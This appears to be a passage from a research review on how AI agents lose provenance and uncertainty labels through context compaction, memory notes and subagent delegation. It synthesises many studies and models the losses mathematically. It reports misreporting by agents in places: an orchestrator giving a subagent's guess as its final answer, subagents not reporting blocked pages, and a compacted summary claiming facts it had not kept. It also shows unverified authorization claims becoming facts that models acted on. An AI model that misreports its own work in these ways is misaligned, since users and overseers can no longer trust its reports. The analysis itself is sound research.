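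The inequality holds only while the history can affect the action through the summary alone, so it stops applying once the agent reopens the email or asks the user. General knowledge that anonymous accusations often go unchecked helps an agent guess about such claims as a group, but it doesn't show whether somebody checked this one. The inequality also sets only an upper limit on how much of the history can inform the action, and an agent may well ignore a label that survived.

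### How often an "unverified" mark survives

Hu measured the loss in ordinary handoffs. The inputs contained a claim, marked "(UNVERIFIED)", that some action was authorized. Five models wrote 12 summaries each, and five wrote 50 memory notes each; four models did both. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 graded all 310 texts.

Hu distinguishes literal loss, where the exact mark is gone, from semantic loss, where the text presents the authorization as fact, with no wording to show that it is unverified. The sentence "Planner-Agent asserts it, but this has not been verified" has lost the mark but kept its meaning, so searching only for the mark would overstate how often the meaning is lost.

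| Model | Memory notes: literal loss | Memory notes: semantic loss | Summaries: semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 60% | 36% | 1 of 12 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74% | 44% | not in this test |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88% | 60% | 0 of 12 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | not in this test | not in this test | 0 of 12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 94% | 66% | 5 to 7 of 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 90% | 0 of 12 |

Overall, 10 to 13 percent of the summaries dropped the verification status entirely, and 17 percent either dropped or weakened it. The smallest model wrote nearly all of the summaries that dropped it. The memory notes lost it far more often, 36 to 90 percent of the time.

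The last row is the most informative because Llama-3.1-8B kept the status in all 12 of its summaries but lost it in 90 percent of its memory notes. The model could apparently recognize the status as something to keep, so the contrast suggests that the kind of text a developer asks for can matter more than the model's ability. A memory note is supposed to hold a fact, and "authorized" looks like a fact even without its status. However, the two tests used different prompts and scenarios, and 12 summaries is a small sample.

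The percentages are weak evidence about current agents, because the models tested have between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters and are about two years old. The results also depend on which model does the grading. GPT-4o-mini judged that 75 percent of the same summaries had lost the status, about six times the figure from the stronger grading models.

Several of the models that Hu used to approve or refuse actions approved risky ones far more often once the claim of authorization no longer carried its mark.

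### Where lost standing is the main error

Hu planted a marked claim in every input, so the audit can't show how many of the errors in real memories come from lost labels. Kwon addressed that question by collecting bad memory entries and sorting them by what had gone wrong. In Kwon's leading example, an agent is told that "someone said Alice was promoted this morning", and the memory system stores that Alice became an administrator on August 3, 2026.

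Of 20 bad entries from conversational hearsay, 11 had lost a hedge, an attribution, a negation or a limit on scope. Only two of 29 bad entries from business email had lost any of these, and the other 27 were claims that the model had invented or wrongly inferred. For example, one entry stated that "Lynn works with Steve in logistics", but the sender of the email had only asked Lynn and Steve whether logistics could build a report.

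Kwon constructed the hearsay conversations for an earlier paper, *Manufactured Confidence*, so 11 of 20 is an upper bound for that setting, not an estimate for ordinary conversation. The labels for the email entries are also noisy. One person assigned them all and, when relabeling 40 entries blind, repeated the original label only 28 times. The contrast between the two settings still looks real, because the email sample deliberately included a high proportion of entries that Kwon's checker had flagged. That should have inflated the count of lost hedges and sources, but the count was only two.

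The checker doesn't use a language model. For each stored sentence, it finds the source sentence that shares the most content words, then uses word lists to check whether a negation, condition, hedge, attribution or date is missing. It also looks for conclusions stored without their inputs and totals that no longer add up. If no source sentence matches, it reports the entry as uncheckable instead of passing it.

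How well this works depends on the kind of wording. In sentences that other researchers had annotated, the lists found 94 percent of negations, 66 percent of hedges and 49 percent of attributions. English has fairly few explicit ways to say "not", but people keep finding new ways to say that they heard something somewhere. Kwon added forty terms to catch hedges and attributions in a set of difficult examples. Detection rose from 25 to 92 percent on that set, but was 14 percent on a new set of similar examples. The checker missed phrases such as "overheard", "scuttlebutt" and "my sense is".

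The main checks can't detect invented claims because they only test for missing information. They also miss the change from "Alice can access the test server" to "Alice has server access", because detecting it requires knowing that a test server is one of several servers.

Kwon also ran the checker on mem0, an existing memory system for agents. The checker flagged five of the eight entries that mem0 had made from hedged hearsay. Mem0 had turned an undated rumor that Alice now had admin access after a reorganization into a promotion in "late July or early August 2026". The checker also wrongly flagged one of five entries made from well-sourced statements.

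### When a missing label does no harm

False alarms were much more common in the business email, where only about a third of the flagged entries were bad. According to Kwon, dropped hedges and sources were usually harmless there because nobody disputed the claims. Kwon also concedes that a news summary can acceptably omit "according to the AP".

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, raises a similar objection to Peters and Chin-Yee. Abstracts, especially in elite medical journals, are among the most cautious texts scientists write, so almost any attempt to explain one will count as overgeneralizing. Readers expect a summary to interpret somewhat, and researchers generalize more freely in their own discussion sections. Grawitch also tried the study's three prompts on newer versions of ChatGPT and Claude, using the study itself as the text, and didn't reliably see the broadening. This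 tested only one article, and Belem and colleagues found that newer models still change how certain a claim sounds, but the result is a reason not to assume that rates measured on older models apply to newer ones.

The objection holds for most labels. An agent that matches invoices to payments doesn't need the history of every ledger row, and a full seven-part label on each item would be longer than the item.

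That argument is less convincing when the summary replaces the original. A doctor who reads a loose summary of a trial can open the paper, but an agent may have nothing else to consult after compaction. The summarizer also has to choose what to drop before anyone knows the next step. The source of the kickback claim is irrelevant while the agent is adding up payments, but becomes the most important thing about the claim when the user asks whether to suspend the supplier.

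A summarizer could reasonably save space by leaving routine ledger entries unlabelled and labelling only allegations, guesses and permissions. But this is safe only if it labels those exceptions reliably. Otherwise, an unlabelled sentence is as ambiguous as the unlabelled "this action is authorized" in Hu's notes. This is one argument for giving the label its own field, where a blank would at least be noticeable.

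## What happens when summaries are written from earlier summaries

Because each compaction starts from the previous summary, an omission is usually permanent. If the first summary in the invoice case contains "According to an email, the supplier pays kickbacks", the second summarizer can't add that the email was unsigned. A summarizer that still had the email could include details that an earlier summary left out.

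Codex warns its users that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate", according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026).

### How long a label lasts

In the simplest model, a label survives each rewrite with the same probability r, regardless of what happened before. Its chance of surviving n rewrites is then:

```
P(n) = r^n
```

This calculation includes only rewrites that keep the claim, so r^n is also the expected share of surviving claims that still have their labels. With r = 0.9, that share is 0.59 after five rewrites and 0.35 after ten. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 28 compactions at the lowest threshold Salle and colleagues tested. For a label to have an even chance of lasting through that many, r would have to be almost 0.98.

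The first rewrite usually does the most damage, although the model assigns the same risk to every rewrite. Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, asked a small language model 1,146 questions about ten simulated software projects. It answered 90.1 percent correctly with the whole conversation in view and 11.8 percent with none of it. They then summarized each conversation to a sixth of its length, added about 60,000 tokens of new work on the same project, and repeated the cycle twice. Accuracy fell to 43.2 percent after the first cycle and was still 36.8 percent after the third.

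Two other studies show the same flattening. The last column gives what r^n would predict from the first rewrite alone:

| What the study counted | Kept after one rewrite | Kept later | Predicted by r^n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers above the no-conversation level (Dennis and colleagues) | 40% | 32% after three | 6% |
| ProgramBench rules that the summary restates (Salle and colleagues) | 69% | 36% after ten | 3% |
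| Radiology sentences that sound no more certain than the original (Belem and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5) | 80% | 60% after five | 33% |

These figures are rough. The first cycle in Dennis and colleagues' test also adds new material, so compression doesn't explain the whole drop. Salle and colleagues pool results from three models. Claude Opus 4.6 lost the fewest rules and compacted least often, so the later points come mostly from the models that lose more rules.

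Label loss slows over successive rewrites partly because some labels are more durable than others. Suppose half of them always survive and the other half survive each rewrite with probability 0.8. The average chance of surviving the first rewrite is 0.9, but most of the fragile labels are lost early and the durable ones remain. After ten rewrites, 55 percent of the labels are left, compared with 35 percent if every label had a 0.9 chance of surviving each rewrite.

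A label can also become easier to lose as its wording weakens. "An unsigned email alleges" may become "according to an email", which is easier to cut in the next summary. Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase their own output five times. For scientific findings, nearly all the change in certainty came with the first paraphrase. For radiology sentences, the share that sounded more certain than the original kept growing, from 20 to 40 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. This may be because the radiology text had about three times as many expressions of uncertainty per word, which left more to remove in later paraphrases, but Belem and colleagues don't claim to have shown this.

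Labels in the same passage may also disappear together. Saha (2026), in *Delivery, Not Storage*, put an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 through 108 compactions while it audited 64 source files. At the start, Saha showed it ten invented facts, such as a code for a build freeze, and then deleted the file that contained them. Every summary had either all ten facts or none, and 106 of the 108, including the first, had none. Partway through, one of the agent's searches happened to turn up the facts again. The next two summaries contained all ten, and the one after that contained none. This was one run with a small model. But if labels generally behave like this, r^n may give the right average while badly underestimating the chance of losing every label at once. With r = 0.9, ten labels that are always kept or lost together would all vanish in one rewrite out of ten, which would almost never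 happen if they were independent.

False statements can last much longer. In a second run, Saha's agent lost track of its assignment and invented a numbering scheme that included a "Phase 52", although the audit had only 16 phases. The scheme then kept appearing in the summaries. In a pilot run, a summary stated that the agent had kept all ten facts, but the summary listed none of them.

Repetition can also make guesses look better supported, because Min and Chen count an earlier summary as a source. The share of entries without a source fell from 29.2 percent at the first compaction to 12.6 percent from the third on, but the summaries' grounding didn't improve by as much. The compressor wrote new plans at each compaction, and every summary still had about four unsupported decisions or to-dos.

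### Separating one compression from many

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) compares a summary of a summary with a summary of the same length written from the original, which none of the studies above does. It uses 56 small text games with hidden rules.

In one game the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps display the settings that the dials need. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials match and the player has made another move first. The game ends if the player doesn't complete the operation correctly within three moves of pressing the first button. None of these rules are shown on the screen. Liu calls one play-through a life and scores it from 0 to 5 by how far the player gets. Consecutive lives use versions with the same rules but different layouts and starting values,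 so remembering a route doesn't help. The names are random invented words, so a model can't recall the rules from its training either.

For each game, Liu also prepared a note stating all the rules in at most 300 characters. The weakest model in the study reached the goal in 95.8 percent of lives with this note and 0.6 percent without it. So a note of that length can give an agent all the rules in a form it can use.

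The main comparison covers eight lives under four conditions:

| Condition | Who plays | What the player receives | What the writer of a note sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | one agent, all eight lives | its whole history | there is no note |
| Record relay | eight agents, one life each | the record of all earlier lives | there is no note |
| Compaction relay | eight agents, one life each | a 300-character note | the previous note, its own life and the record of all earlier lives |
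| Relay | eight agents, one life each | a 300-character note | the previous note and its own life |

Each condition differs from the next in one respect, so the total loss splits into three parts. M, F, C and R are the average scores in lives five to eight, in the order of the table:

```
M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

M − F   cost of changing the agent
F − C   cost of compressing once
C − R   cost of compressing repeatedly
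```

All six models did worse in the relay than with their full memory. The last column divides the loss by how much the memory agent improved on a single life with no information:

| Model | Relay | Memory | Loss | Share of learning lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.12 | 4.57 | 0.44 | 19% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.77 | 4.41 | 0.64 | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.40 | 3.07 | 0.67 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.94 | 2.52 | 0.59 | 48% |
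| GPT-6 Luna | 1.87 | 2.13 | 0.26 | 30% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (31 games) | 1.79 | 2.22 | 0.43 | 39% |

For four of the six models, a chain of eight agents did about as well as one agent had after four lives. For the other two, the chain only matched one agent after 2.5 and 3 lives. The models lost almost nothing on easy games. GPT-6.1 Sol lost 0.03 points on games that its memory agent solved within two lives, and 1.01 points on games that it solved after the fourth life or never.

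Liu ran all four conditions with three models, each on the ten games where it had lost most:

| Model | Changing the agent | Compressing once | Compressing repeatedly | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 1.31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 2.59 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 2.03 |

Writing each note from the full record recovered 82 percent of the loss for Astra and 70 percent for Sol, but only 40 percent for Terra. Astra's figure overstates the recovery, because fresh agents given the record did better than the original agent. Measured against the fresh agents' result, the record-based notes recovered 60 percent.

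Choosing the ten worst games also exaggerates the gain, since some will have scored badly by chance and would have improved on a second try anyway. The effect is smaller but still substantial across all 56 games, where Sol recovered 0.39 of its 0.64 points, or about 61 percent.

Note length wasn't the main problem. On its ten worst games, Sol scored 1.65 with ordinary 300-character notes, 3.47 with 300-character notes written from the record, and 3.83 with ordinary 1,500-character notes. Liu thinks a longer note partly substitutes for the record because it has room for observations the writer can't yet explain.

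Better instructions didn't make up the difference. Liu tried three on the same ten games:

- Asking Sol to revise the inherited note instead of writing a new one gave 1.98, against 1.65 for the plain request.
- Asking for a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open gave 1.57. At 600 characters the ledger gave 1.95, against 2.48 for the plain request.
- Asking it to mark what it had verified and to record unexplained observations gave 3.49 at 1,500 characters, against 3.83.

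### What the experiment implies for source labels

Liu's experiment measures lost knowledge and lost observations, not source labels. Everything an agent learns comes from the same game, and no anonymous informant can mislead it. The third instruction comes closest to asking for labels, but Liu scored progress in the game, not whether the marks survived. Marking rules as verified didn't help agents play. The experiment doesn't show whether such an instruction would keep an "unverified" mark attached to the kickback claim.

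The way facts moved between notes is still informative. For Sol, a fact that one note stated correctly was correct in the next 89 percent of the time. At that rate alone, 44 percent of the facts would last through seven handoffs. But the share of correct facts rose, from 30 percent in the first note to 50 percent by the fifth, because each new agent played the game and could work out what was missing. A missing fact appeared in the next note 14 percent of the time. The survival model needs one more term to allow for this. Let x_n be the share of facts that note n states correctly and q the chance that a missing fact appears in the next note:

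```
x_(n+1) = r·x_n + q·(1 − x_n)

long-run level = q / (1 − r + q)
```

With r = 0.89 and q = 0.14, the long-run level is 56 percent, close to the 50 percent that Liu observed. For most source labels, q is close to zero, because later work doesn't recover the lost information. Matching more invoices, for example, won't reveal that the email was unsigned. If q is zero, the long-run level is also zero.

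Liu's results appear to conflict with the earlier ones. In most of those studies the first compression did the most damage, whereas for Liu's two strongest models repetition did more. This is probably because the tasks differ. Dennis and colleagues asked about facts that the original conversation stated outright. Liu's agents had to piece rules together from several lives, and each note left out pieces before any agent could combine them.

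Some parts of a source label, such as "unsigned", are like the stated facts in Liu's games, because a summary either includes them or doesn't. Independence is more like a hidden rule, because the agent has to work it out by comparing sources. To notice that two web pages copied the same forum post, an agent must still have the first page's source when it reads the second, perhaps three compactions later. At the first compaction, it has no reason to think the source will matter. Repeated compression should therefore be especially harmful to an agent's ability to tell whether its sources are independent, though this is an inference from Liu's games and Liu didn't test it.

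### Chains of people and chains of models

Psychologists have studied this kind of transmission for almost a century. In *Remembering* (1932), Frederic Bartlett described experiments in which each person retold a story from the previous person's version. *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) reviews later research and reports that retellings become simpler and more alike, express less uncertainty and lose the connection between claims and their sources.

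The theory of iterated learning gives such chains a mathematical form. In the version that Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish published in 2007, each learner sees only what the previous learner produced, combines it with prior expectations by Bayes' rule, and produces something for the next. Write h for one learner's belief, d for the text that this learner passes on, and h′ for the next learner's belief. If learners choose beliefs in proportion to their posterior probability, then:

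```
Σ_h p(h) Σ_d p(d|h) p(h′|d) = Σ_d p(d) p(h′|d) = p(h′)
```

Once the beliefs in a chain of learners match the learners' prior expectations, they continue to match them. Under mild conditions, every chain eventually reaches this state, whatever the first learner saw. For source labels, this suggests that if a model expects the statements in a summary to be established facts, a long enough chain of summaries will present allegations as established facts. The theory predicts the direction of this change but not its rate, because language models aren't ideal Bayesian learners and real agents keep receiving new evidence.

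Ghafouri and Ferrara had Gemini 3 Flash pass a 195-word news article about library renovations through 100 separate chains of 100 steps, asking it at each step to share the important parts with the next AI agent. On average, 34 percent of the 26 details they tracked survived. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, after which the texts settled at about 50 words. The name of the city survived in every chain. Hedges had a half-life of one step, and direct quotations lasted one to three steps. However, the article contained only two phrases that they counted as hedges, and one of them, "acknowledged concerns", is hardly a hedge. Asking the model to write for a human reader at the end of the chain restored almost none of the lost details.

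They also started chains from ten texts about artificial sweeteners that made the same claims with very different degrees of certainty. On a certainty scale from 0 to 10, the texts began between 2.4 and 7.2 and nearly all ended close to 4.4, so cautious texts became more confident and confident texts more cautious. This fits the prediction of drift toward a default, although nobody measured the model's default beforehand. Repeated rewriting therefore doesn't always inflate certainty, but it leaves a speculation and a well-supported finding sounding alike to the reader.

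A third test, which bears on attribution, started with a text that set out three views on data privacy, using phrases such as "one perspective" and "some observers suggest". After 100 steps, fewer than one of the three views remained on average, and the texts had moved toward an impersonal framework. The disagreement could still appear as a list of considerations, but with no position attributed to anyone.

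Human chains can do better than this when the task lets people check their messages. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues had chains of eight people play unfamiliar video games. Each player had two lives and left a message for the next. As Liu recounts, the chains learned about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. Liu's chains of models didn't, but they also faced a new version of the game in every life and many rules that a player couldn't discover in one life, so the comparison doesn't show that people are better at this.

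### Writing each summary from the record

Liu recommends keeping the complete record outside the context window and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. In the survival model, this changes a label's chance of being in the summary after n compactions from r^n to r, because an omission lasts only until the next rewrite. With r = 0.9, the chance at the tenth compaction is 90 percent instead of 35 percent. The label may still be missing when the agent needs it.

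*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that under repeated lossy summarizing, errors in the final results will grow faster than the number of compactions, because a stored mistake influences the next summary. With a memory that can go back to raw copies, it predicts that errors will stay roughly flat. Evidence for the first prediction is mixed. In Salle and colleagues' tests, more compactions were associated with lower scores for GPT-5.3-Codex, from about eight compactions on, but not for Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

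One alternative that Salle and colleagues tried, saving the full history to a file, lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score on PaperBench from 0.38 to about 0.24. This suggests that we shouldn't assume a saved record will help by itself. But it doesn't test Liu's remedy, because the summarizer still worked from the current context and the agent had to decide to open the file.

The remedy's main cost is rereading. If each compaction covers T new tokens, then n compactions read:

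```
running summary:    about n·T
from the record:    T + 2T + … + nT = n(n + 1)/2 · T
```

If each compaction covers 150,000 new tokens, ten compactions would read about 1.5 million tokens the ordinary way and 8.25 million if each one reread the whole record. Because the record only grows at the end, the harness can avoid some of this work by reusing earlier computation. Summarizing also adds delay. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (Cim, Topcu and colleagues, 2026) found that even ordinary summarizing took up to 62 percent of an agent's running time when it happened often.

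Models also summarize long records poorly. Across the four open-weight models that Cim and colleagues tested, summaries were 48 percent as long as the input when it was about 2,000 tokens, but only 3 percent as long when it was about 98,000. Asking for more detail made little difference, and summaries of the same long text varied widely from run to run. Liu's records were short by comparison, so the 70 to 82 percent figure may not apply to an agent that has worked for days.

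In the example above, the record outgrows a window of one million tokens at the seventh compaction, and from then on the harness has to divide it among several calls. Cim and colleagues split the history into blocks and summarize them in parallel. Each call reads everything up to and including its block but summarizes only that block, and the harness joins the results in order. A harness could adapt this to a record of any length by giving each call only as much earlier text as fits in the window. If it never rewrites a finished block summary, each claim is compressed only once.

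The joined text keeps growing, though. If summaries had the average length that Cim and colleagues measured, splitting a record of one million tokens into blocks of 4,000 would produce about 260,000 tokens of summaries. Blocks of 98,000 tokens would reduce this to about 31,000, but each block would be compressed much more heavily.

Summarizing the summaries in groups keeps the length down without rewriting each claim many times. If 64 block summaries are combined eight at a time, each claim goes through three rewrites, in the block summary, the group summary and the final summary. In a running summary, a claim from the first block would go through 64. With r = 0.9, a label has a 73 percent chance of surviving the grouped method and about a 0.1 percent chance of surviving the running summary. The real gap is probably smaller, since later rewrites tend to do less damage than the first.

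The harness can also search the record instead of rereading it. Min and Chen's method already looks up passages related to each entry in a draft summary, but it searches only tool outputs since the previous compaction. Extending the search to the whole record would let the summarizer find the unsigned email behind the kickback claim and restore the label. The search would be less likely to recover the user's instruction about contacting suppliers if the draft had dropped it, because no entry would prompt a search for it.

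All of these methods require the harness to keep the record from the start. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a practitioner's guide by Stephanie Jarmak, recommends saving every permitted raw trace from the first run, marking every summary as derived, and making sure the harness can regenerate each summary from the trace. It also treats deletion as part of the design. If the company has to erase the kickback email, it must also erase the summaries that repeat it, and it can find them only if the harness has recorded which summaries drew on that email.

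## What is lost between a subagent and the agent that called it

Delegation shortens text twice, once when the orchestrator condenses what it knows into a brief and again when the subagent condenses what it finds into a report. Neither agent ever had the other's context, unlike an agent after compaction, which can no longer see its own earlier work.

### One delegation, there and back

Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, tested a common arrangement:

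1. The orchestrator calls a tool whose argument is a free-text brief.
2. The harness starts a subagent with a fresh context, which holds only a standing instruction and the brief.
3. The subagent searches the web and opens pages. All of that text stays in its own context.
4. The subagent writes a final answer. The harness returns the answer to the orchestrator as the result of the tool call and passes on nothing else.

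The brief that an agent gives a subagent and the report it gets back are both short. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) analyzed logs of coding sessions with Claude Code and Codex, where briefs averaged 2,640 characters and reports 5,054. The result of a single tool call averaged 4,194 characters, so the average report on everything a subagent did is only about a fifth longer than the average output of one tool call.

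In the invoice case, suppose that the orchestrator wants to know who runs the supplier. It writes this brief:

> Someone split three payments to this supplier to avoid approval. Find out who runs it and whether they have ties to our purchasing department.

The subagent tries the commercial register, which refuses access. A business directory from 2021 names Jana Orlik as the director. The search results also list a newspaper article about new management at the supplier, but the subagent doesn't open it. In its reasoning, it notes that the directory may be out of date. Then it returns this report:

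> The supplier's director is Jana Orlik. No ties to the purchasing department found.

| Direction | In the writer's context | In the text that crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Down | the model's guess that someone split the payments, made after reading an unsigned email | "Someone split three payments" |
| Down | the user's instruction not to contact suppliers without asking | nothing |
| Up | the register's refusal | nothing |
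| Up | an unread article about new management | nothing |
| Up | a directory entry from 2021 and a doubt about whether it is current | "The supplier's director is Jana Orlik" |
| Up | a search that never reached the best sources | "No ties to the purchasing department found" |

The last line loses the most, because the value of a negative finding depends on what was searched. "No ties found" would be informative if the subagent had checked the full register, but it means almost nothing if the subagent read only one old directory page, and the calling agent sees the same words in both cases.

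Delegation can also change the message role attached to a piece of information. In the orchestrator's transcript, the guess about the payments was in an assistant message, which marked it as the model's own. If the harness delivers the brief as a user message, the guess arrives in a role that normally carries the user's authority. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, uses the term "safety attribute laundering" for cases where information loses its source and then appears to have a stronger role than its origin justifies. The subagent's report comes back as a tool result, just like the ledger rows, although a model wrote it. The tool's name still shows that the text came from a subagent, but not which sentences are based on a source.

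Even a single value can lose the record of its source when one agent passes it to another. In an example from *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), one agent holds "amount=500 (source: user_input)" and the next receives "amount: 500". The second agent can use the number, but it can't tell whether the user asked for 500 or another agent calculated it. The example comes from a catalogue of threats, not from an observed failure. Permissions can lose their limits in the same way. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an approval to send a report to one recipient has to keep that limit when an agent summarizes it. A brief that reads "the user approved sending the report" leaves out the recipient.

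### What briefs leave out

It is hard to measure how often briefs omit something important, because researchers first have to decide what the subagent needed. Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) could count exactly how often briefs omitted one needed item in *AppSci-Bench*, which tests how well models build agents for business tasks. In their harness, an orchestrator interviews a simulated customer and hands the coding to a subagent. For some tasks, the finished agent receives documents in a field called `file_data`. The orchestrator's instructions contain this name, but the subagent sees only what the orchestrator writes to it.

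One brief for building a contract-review agent described the document text as "whatever is in the input". The subagent guessed three field names, all wrong, so the finished agent never received the contracts.

The audit covered 292 builds by seven models. In 29 builds, the orchestrator had the field name but never passed it on. All 29 were among the 126 builds that had to handle attachments, and 24 came from the contract-review task, whose specification had no separate section on the interface. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never made this omission. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each made it in four of 18 builds, and GPT-OSS-120B made it in eight of 18. Srivastava and colleagues also ran Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in Claude Code or Codex, where the same agent read the specification and wrote the code. None of the agents built this way failed to read attachments.

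The count is a lower bound on lost context because it covers only one literal name and excludes cases in which the orchestrator passed the name on after the subagent had written the code. The orchestrator already had guidance to "include relevant context", so a general instruction like this isn't enough for most models.

A test can reveal a missing field name because it breaks the program, but losing a source label doesn't cause an error. The rate of about one build in ten is therefore not an estimate of how often source labels are lost.

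*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* has a broader estimate. It uses 1,012 transcripts of multi-agent systems in which annotators had already marked failures of coordination. The annotations cover whole runs, so the chance that a single brief goes wrong has to come from how failures increase with the number of handoffs, h:

```
P(failure) = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − q)^h
```

Here, a is a system's failure rate from other causes, and q is the chance that one brief sends a subagent off target. The fitted q is 0.061, or about one brief in sixteen. A narrower definition of failure gives about one in forty. The estimate comes almost entirely from one system whose number of handoffs varied enough to fit the curve. It is probably too high, because a run that has gone wrong tends to loop, which adds handoffs.

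### What briefs add

Stojanovska and colleagues found that orchestrators also put false information into briefs. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. The questions asked for the publication years of books, the ages of Nobel laureates when they received the prize, countries' economic growth rates, and the launch years of products. Each prompt asked for several unrelated facts, which should suit delegation. Each dataset had one set of questions about facts from before the models' training data ended and another about facts from afterwards.

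A single agent searched the web itself. Under forced delegation, the orchestrator had to hand each item to a subagent running the same model. Under optional delegation, it could also answer from memory. The table shows average accuracy across models and datasets:

| | Older facts | Recent facts |
|---|---|---|
| No web search | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |
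| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |

On average, delegation barely lowered scores on older facts and lowered them by about ten points on recent ones, but the effect varied widely. On recent growth rates, GPT-5 scored 0.89 alone but 0.35 when forced to delegate, whereas forced delegation raised Qwen's scores on recent products by as much as 25 points.

Each subagent had two searches and three page visits for its one brief, the same as the single agent had per item, so a smaller search budget doesn't explain the drop. But the single agent could save searches on easy items and use them on hard ones, which may account for part of its lead.

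The gap between older and recent facts suggests that the orchestrator was drawing on its memory. When orchestrators wrote briefs about books, they often added details the user hadn't given, such as the author or the kind of work. GPT-5 specified the kind of work in up to 98 percent of its briefs about older books. Under forced delegation, 93 percent of these additions were correct for older books but only 6 percent for recent ones. When GPT-5 worked alone and added the same kind of detail to its search queries for recent books, it was right 63 percent of the time.

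One question was about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, but GPT-5's brief to the subagent asked for the release year of Lord Huron's song of the same name. The subagent correctly answered 2015, which was the wrong answer to the user's question.

In another case, GPT-5, acting as the orchestrator, asked a subagent for the release year of the most notable film called *The Calamity Club*, which is also the title of a 2026 novel. The novel came up three times in the subagent's search results, but the subagent guessed 1913, and the orchestrator gave that guess as its final answer. The orchestrator hadn't marked "film" as its own assumption in the brief, and it omitted from the final answer that 1913 was a guess.

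Such mistakes are easy to make in this test, because the prompt that Stojanovska and colleagues quote requests the release years of a list of titles without mentioning books. But the single agents faced the same ambiguity and did better. Stojanovska and colleagues suggest that this is because an agent working alone can see both its assumption and the search results that contradict it. Delegation splits these between the orchestrator, which has the assumption, and the subagent, which has the results.

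Banning assumptions would also do harm. One orchestrator helped its subagent find the right book by correctly naming Kristen Ashley as the author of *Sebring*. A better brief might keep an assumed detail but mark it as uncertain: "The user gave only the title. It may be a film." The subagent would then have a reason to reconsider if it found a novel. Stojanovska and colleagues didn't test this approach.

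### What reports leave out

An agent that browses the web itself sees the error when a page is blocked and can try another site, but an orchestrator learns of the error only if its subagent reports it. In one run, the orchestrator told its subagent to use the World Bank's website, where the page was blocked. The subagent didn't report this, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that were blocked too.

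Pages often refused access in all setups, on 13 percent of visits for single agents and 17 to 20 percent under delegation. On items where a page had refused access, single agents still answered about 73 percent correctly, compared with 54 percent under forced delegation and 52 percent under optional delegation. The items may not have been equally hard, so the comparison doesn't prove that unreported errors caused the difference.

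Stojanovska and colleagues tested this by telling subagents to report every page they couldn't open, with its address. On recent growth rates, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 0.43 to 0.51 under optional delegation and from 0.35 to 0.44 under forced delegation, still far below the 0.89 it reached alone. Accuracy for gpt-oss-120b fell by eight and nine points. With only 30 prompts in the dataset, most of these changes are within the margin of error. Reporting failures didn't close the gap, probably in part because the orchestrator had no search tool of its own and could respond only by writing another brief.

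Subagents' reports also leave out how they obtained a figure. In an account published by the Agentic AI Foundation, a team that runs a shared assistant describes how one of its agents might return "Tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week" without giving the query, the age of the data or the definition of success, or saying whether the figure came from a sample. The orchestrator would then state the number as fact. The team called this the biggest gap it had encountered and designed a structured report format to close it.

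Doubts about a source can disappear in the same way. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) had agents in Claude Code answer questions from a folder that included material of dubious origin. When Claude Opus 5 read the material itself, it noted the missing provenance in all 180 runs. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 read it as a subagent, its reports included that warning in only 96 of 180 runs.

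Opus 5 accepted the dubious claim once when it read the files itself and 75 times when it relied on Haiku's reports. It accepted the claim after 21 of the 96 reports that included the warning and 54 of the 84 that omitted it. This difference suggests that the warning mattered, but Wang and Mannby call the analysis associational because the experiment didn't control what the subagent included. The reports that omitted the warning may have differed in other ways too. With a second set of files, only 55 of 180 reports kept the warning, but its absence didn't reliably predict wrong answers.

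A control with Opus 5 as both orchestrator and subagent helps separate the effect of delegation from the effect of weak reading by the subagent. The orchestrator accepted the claim in none of 180 runs, so delegation alone was not enough to cause the failure in this test. But the control measured only wrong answers, so it doesn't show whether the subagent's reports mentioned the missing provenance or simply left out the dubious claim.

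Delegation can reduce accuracy even when the subagent is as capable as the agent that called it. Stojanovska and colleagues used the same model for the orchestrator and its subagents throughout, and accuracy on recent facts still fell.

### When the orchestrator doubts a correct report

An orchestrator may also trust a report too little when it doesn't include sources. One subagent correctly reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016. The orchestrator remembered the publication year as 2022 and concluded, "Subagent is wrong."

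Such outright rejections were rare. Orchestrators challenged 0.3 percent of correct reports on older facts and 0.2 percent on recent ones. They more often delegated the same question again, doing so after 6.4 percent of correct reports on older facts and 8.8 percent on recent ones. GPT-5 repeated up to 54 percent of its requests about older growth rates.

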